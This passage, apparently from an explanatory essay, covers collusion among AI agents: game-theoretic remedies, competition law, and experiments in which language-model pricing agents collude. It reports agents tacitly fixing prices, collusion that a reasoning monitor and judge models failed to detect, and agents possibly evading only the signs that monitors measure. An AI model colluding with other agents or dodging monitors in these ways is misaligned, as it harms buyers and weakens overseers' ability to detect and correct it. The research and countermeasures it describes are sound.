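Restraint is now the best equilibrium for the agents, but not the only one. The original random equilibrium, in which each agent extracts with probability 0.4, is still an equilibrium because reporting would give an agent an average of $0.4 \times 4 - 0.6 = 1$, less than the 1.2 it already gets. If the agents played this equilibrium, the village would still lose 16 on average. The village does better in the version with the table above because the informer loses less from a mistaken report.

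Equilibria with randomising are harder to protect, because a single action doesn't reveal whether a player has deviated. Geffner and Tennenholtz let players bet on one another's actions. If a player is supposed to choose an action with probability $p$, a bet on it pays $1-p$ when it is right and loses $p$ when it is wrong. Suppose the player really chooses it with probability $p'$. The bet is then worth

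$$p'(1-p) - (1-p')\,p = p' - p$$

on average. It is worth nothing against a player who follows the plan. But if a coalition member is supposed to show heads half the time and shows it 70 percent of the time, a bet on heads is worth 0.2. The other members therefore have a reason to bet, and each correct bet imposes a large penalty on the player it concerns.

The theorem assumes that the designer has a good deal of power. The designer can't change the payoffs of the original outcomes, but can choose any payoffs for outcomes in which an agent uses a new action. For the water agents, the designer would have to detect extraction, then reward the informer and punish the extractor in terms of something they value.

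Geffner and Tennenholtz point out that the designer could bluff, because players never use the new actions in the chosen equilibrium. The bluff would fail once a report went unrewarded, and software agents can share that news quickly. The theorem also applies whether or not the equilibrium harms outsiders, so a cartel's own designer could use it to protect a harmful Nash equilibrium as easily as a regulator could use it to protect a harmless one.

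### What competition law already does

Competition authorities have long banned agreements between rivals to fix prices or share out markets, and rewarded cartel members who inform on the others. Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026) review these methods in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* and look for counterparts that would work on AI agents.

Leniency policies in cartel law give companies an action like Betray. In the United States, the first company to confess to a cartel avoids criminal prosecution, and the European Union has a similar policy. When the European Commission fined a cartel of truck makers 2.93 billion euros in 2016, MAN avoided a fine of about 1.2 billion euros because it had revealed the cartel. Companies that cooperated later got smaller reductions, which gives each member a reason to confess before the others do.

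Authorities also redesign markets to make cartels harder to run. In a sealed-bid auction, a member can undercut the agreed price and win the contract before the others notice. In a container shipping case, the Commission imposed no fine but made the companies stop announcing price rises they weren't committed to, because rivals could use the announcements to coordinate. In France, three mobile operators had avoided selling cheap plans until a fourth entered the market in 2012. The three then launched low-cost brands.

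The law is much weaker where sellers never make an agreement. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* notes that tacit collusion, in which sellers keep prices high just by watching one another, is largely legal in the major economies. It argues that the law tolerates tacit collusion because people have difficulty sustaining it, and that this reason no longer holds if software can sustain it easily. An opponent could reply that a manager may lawfully match a rival's price, so a program that does the same should not face a stricter rule. Buyers lose the same amount in both cases, but a ban on responding to rivals' prices would also forbid the price cuts that competition depends on.

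Recent rules on pricing algorithms mainly address what evidence plaintiffs need and what data the algorithms can use. According to the same paper, a 2025 California law protects plaintiffs who allege collusion without direct evidence of a conspiracy. The settlement RealPage proposed in November 2025 would restrict its use of competitors' confidential data. But the law still relies on signs of intent.

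An agent's written reasoning may not reveal that it is colluding. *Collusion Risks* altered the internal activity of a small DeepSeek model as it set prices, which moved its profit gain, the measure Calvano and colleagues used, from 1 to 78 percent. A model that read its reasoning put the probability of collusion at 32 to 34 percent throughout, and a panel of seven judge models did no better. The paper therefore proposes requiring companies to show that an agent competes, through tests that developers can't study in advance, before they let it make market decisions. This requirement would prevent harm only in situations that resemble the tests.

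### Adapting the methods to AI agents

Idowu and colleagues sort the human methods into five groups and suggest a counterpart for each. The table lists some of their examples, each with a difficulty they discuss.

| Human method | Counterpart for AI agents | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| **Sanctions** | Lower the agent's reward, remove its tools or suspend it | A developer can replace a punished agent with a slightly altered copy |
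| **Leniency and whistleblowing** | Give immunity to the first agent that reports, or pay agents to watch others | Agents may file false reports or take turns colluding and confessing |
| **Monitoring and audits** | Log messages and actions, and inspect some at random | Similar training can make independent agents look coordinated |
| **Market design** | Hide rivals' moves, delay feedback or bring in new agents | Agents may signal through the timing or order of their actions |
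| **Governance** | Separate overseers from operators and keep a human shutdown switch | People can't review millions of interactions a day |

One of their examples, from Banerjee (2023), closely fits the pricing example. Banerjee proposed guaranteeing the revenue of the first seller to cut its price, with payment only if its rivals retaliate. Under the grim strategy, a seller that undercuts earns 10 in the first week and 2.45 a week after that. If the guarantee raised the later weeks to 5, the seller would earn 10 once and 5 a week afterwards, which is better than 5 every week no matter how patient the seller is. Both sellers would then rush to cut their prices, and the guarantor would never have to pay.

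The proposal works by removing the fear of punishment, so it helps only if that fear keeps prices high. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) stresses that agents may also charge high prices because they misread their market, and that this requires a different remedy.

### An experiment with enforced rules

*Institutional AI* tested a stated ban against enforced rules in a Cournot market, where firms choose how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises. Two language models each ran a firm that could make two products, so they could collude by specialising, like the agents in *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents*. The researchers used three models, paired with copies of themselves and with one another, and ran each of the six pairings 15 times under each of three conditions:

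- **No rules.** The models tried to maximise profit.
- **Stated ban.** Their instructions also contained a written prohibition on collusion and market division.
- **Enforced rules.** A program watched public output figures for signs of market division and applied a published scale of penalties. A warning came first, then fines of 35, 75 or 100 percent of a round's profit, and finally suspension. Firms could earn credits towards lower penalties by returning to normal competition.

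The researchers scored each run from 0, for no sign of collusion, to 4, for severe collusion.

| | No rules | Stated ban | Enforced rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Average score** | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| **Runs with strong or severe collusion** | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| **Runs with severe collusion** | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |

Enforcement lowered the average score in all six pairings. The ban had mixed effects, and when GPT-5 Mini was paired with itself, the score rose from 2.93 to 3.60.

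The threat of penalties was not enough on its own, and the program had to act in 81 of 90 runs. It issued 303 warnings and 427 fines and suspended firms 12 times. The scores are also based on the same kinds of concentration and specialisation that triggered the penalties, so firms may have learned to avoid only the measured signs. The scores don't show how much buyers gained.

*Institutional AI* gives a condition for when penalties should deter collusion. If a violation leads to a penalty with probability $p$, the penalty costs $S$ and collusion brings an extra profit of $\Delta\pi$, then deterrence requires

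$$pS \ge \Delta\pi.$$

Joint extraction brings each water agent an extra payoff of 1, so a regulator who catches it a quarter of the time has to impose a penalty of at least 4 to cancel that gain.

The condition may explain why fines failed in *Collusion Risks*. A language model acting as a "Warden" fined two pricing agents, but their average price fell only from 1.67 to 1.64. The fines were generally a few percent of profit, whereas the agents had been earning 23 percent more than under competition. The markets and models also differed, so the size of the fines is only a likely explanation.

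A fine can also fail because it doesn't depend on the harm. Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, draws on a model by Harrington in which a fixed fine leaves a cartel's long-run price unchanged, while damages that grow with the overcharge lower it. Garra tested such damages on DeepSeek-V3.1, using the instruction that had led to the highest prices. On a scale from the competitive price at 0 to the monopoly price at 1, prices averaged 0.57 without intervention, 0.24 with a warning that the market was monitored, and 0.08 with damages. Adding a seller that set random prices near the competitive level pushed the other sellers' prices below the competitive benchmark for that market. Garra ran each condition only seven times, with one model.

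The fines in the Cournot experiment count as transfers under the broad definition used here, because the threat of having to pay is meant to change what a firm chooses. So do the credits, which are something of value promised for good behaviour. A suspension is different, since it takes away the firm's ability to produce. Because the experiment uses fines and credits as well as suspensions, it doesn't show that a regulator can control joint action without changing payoffs. But the money comes from the firms, so the same method could protect a village that has nothing to offer, provided somebody with power over the companies acts for it.

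### Harm to useful cooperation

Betrayal and penalties can break up good agreements as easily as bad ones. Suppose again that Extract means filtering the water, so that the village gains 100 when both agents do it. With the payoffs in the Betray table, the agents would no longer risk filtering together, and the village would lose that gain. The monitor in *Institutional AI* could also flag good behavior, because one of its warning signs is that firms change their output in the same direction at the same time. Two water agents that both cut their pumping during a drought would show this sign.

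Idowu and colleagues warn that heavy sanctions may make agents too cautious to cooperate even when everyone would benefit. The measures can also undermine one another. Restricting messages makes it harder for agents to form a cartel, but can also make it harder for a member to report it.

How much cooperation is worth giving up depends on the size of the harm. Suppose that 19 of every 20 joint plans each produce a total benefit of 6 across everyone, and the other causes a net loss of 100. Preventing all 20 would give up a benefit of 114 to avoid a loss of 100. If the harmful plan instead caused a loss of 10,000, preventing all 20 would avoid far more harm than the benefit it gave up. A regulator could keep most of the benefit by attaching Betray only to plans that harm outsiders, but this would require the same estimate of harm that a floor requires.
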